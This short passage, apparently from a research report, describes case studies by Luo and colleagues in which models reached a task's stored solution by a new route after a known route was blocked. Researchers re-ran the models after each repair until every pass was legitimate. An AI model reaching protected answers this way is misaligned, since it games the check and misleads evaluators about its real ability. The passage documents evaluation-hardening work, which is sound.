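In three case studies, Luo and colleagues found that blocking a known route to a stored solution could leave the same information accessible by another route. They therefore ran the models again after each repair and examined every new pass by the same standard. With the final repairs in place, no attempt reached the protected information, and all the passes were judged legitimate. They don't consider a repaired task ready for reuse if it has no legitimate pass, even if the loophole is closed.
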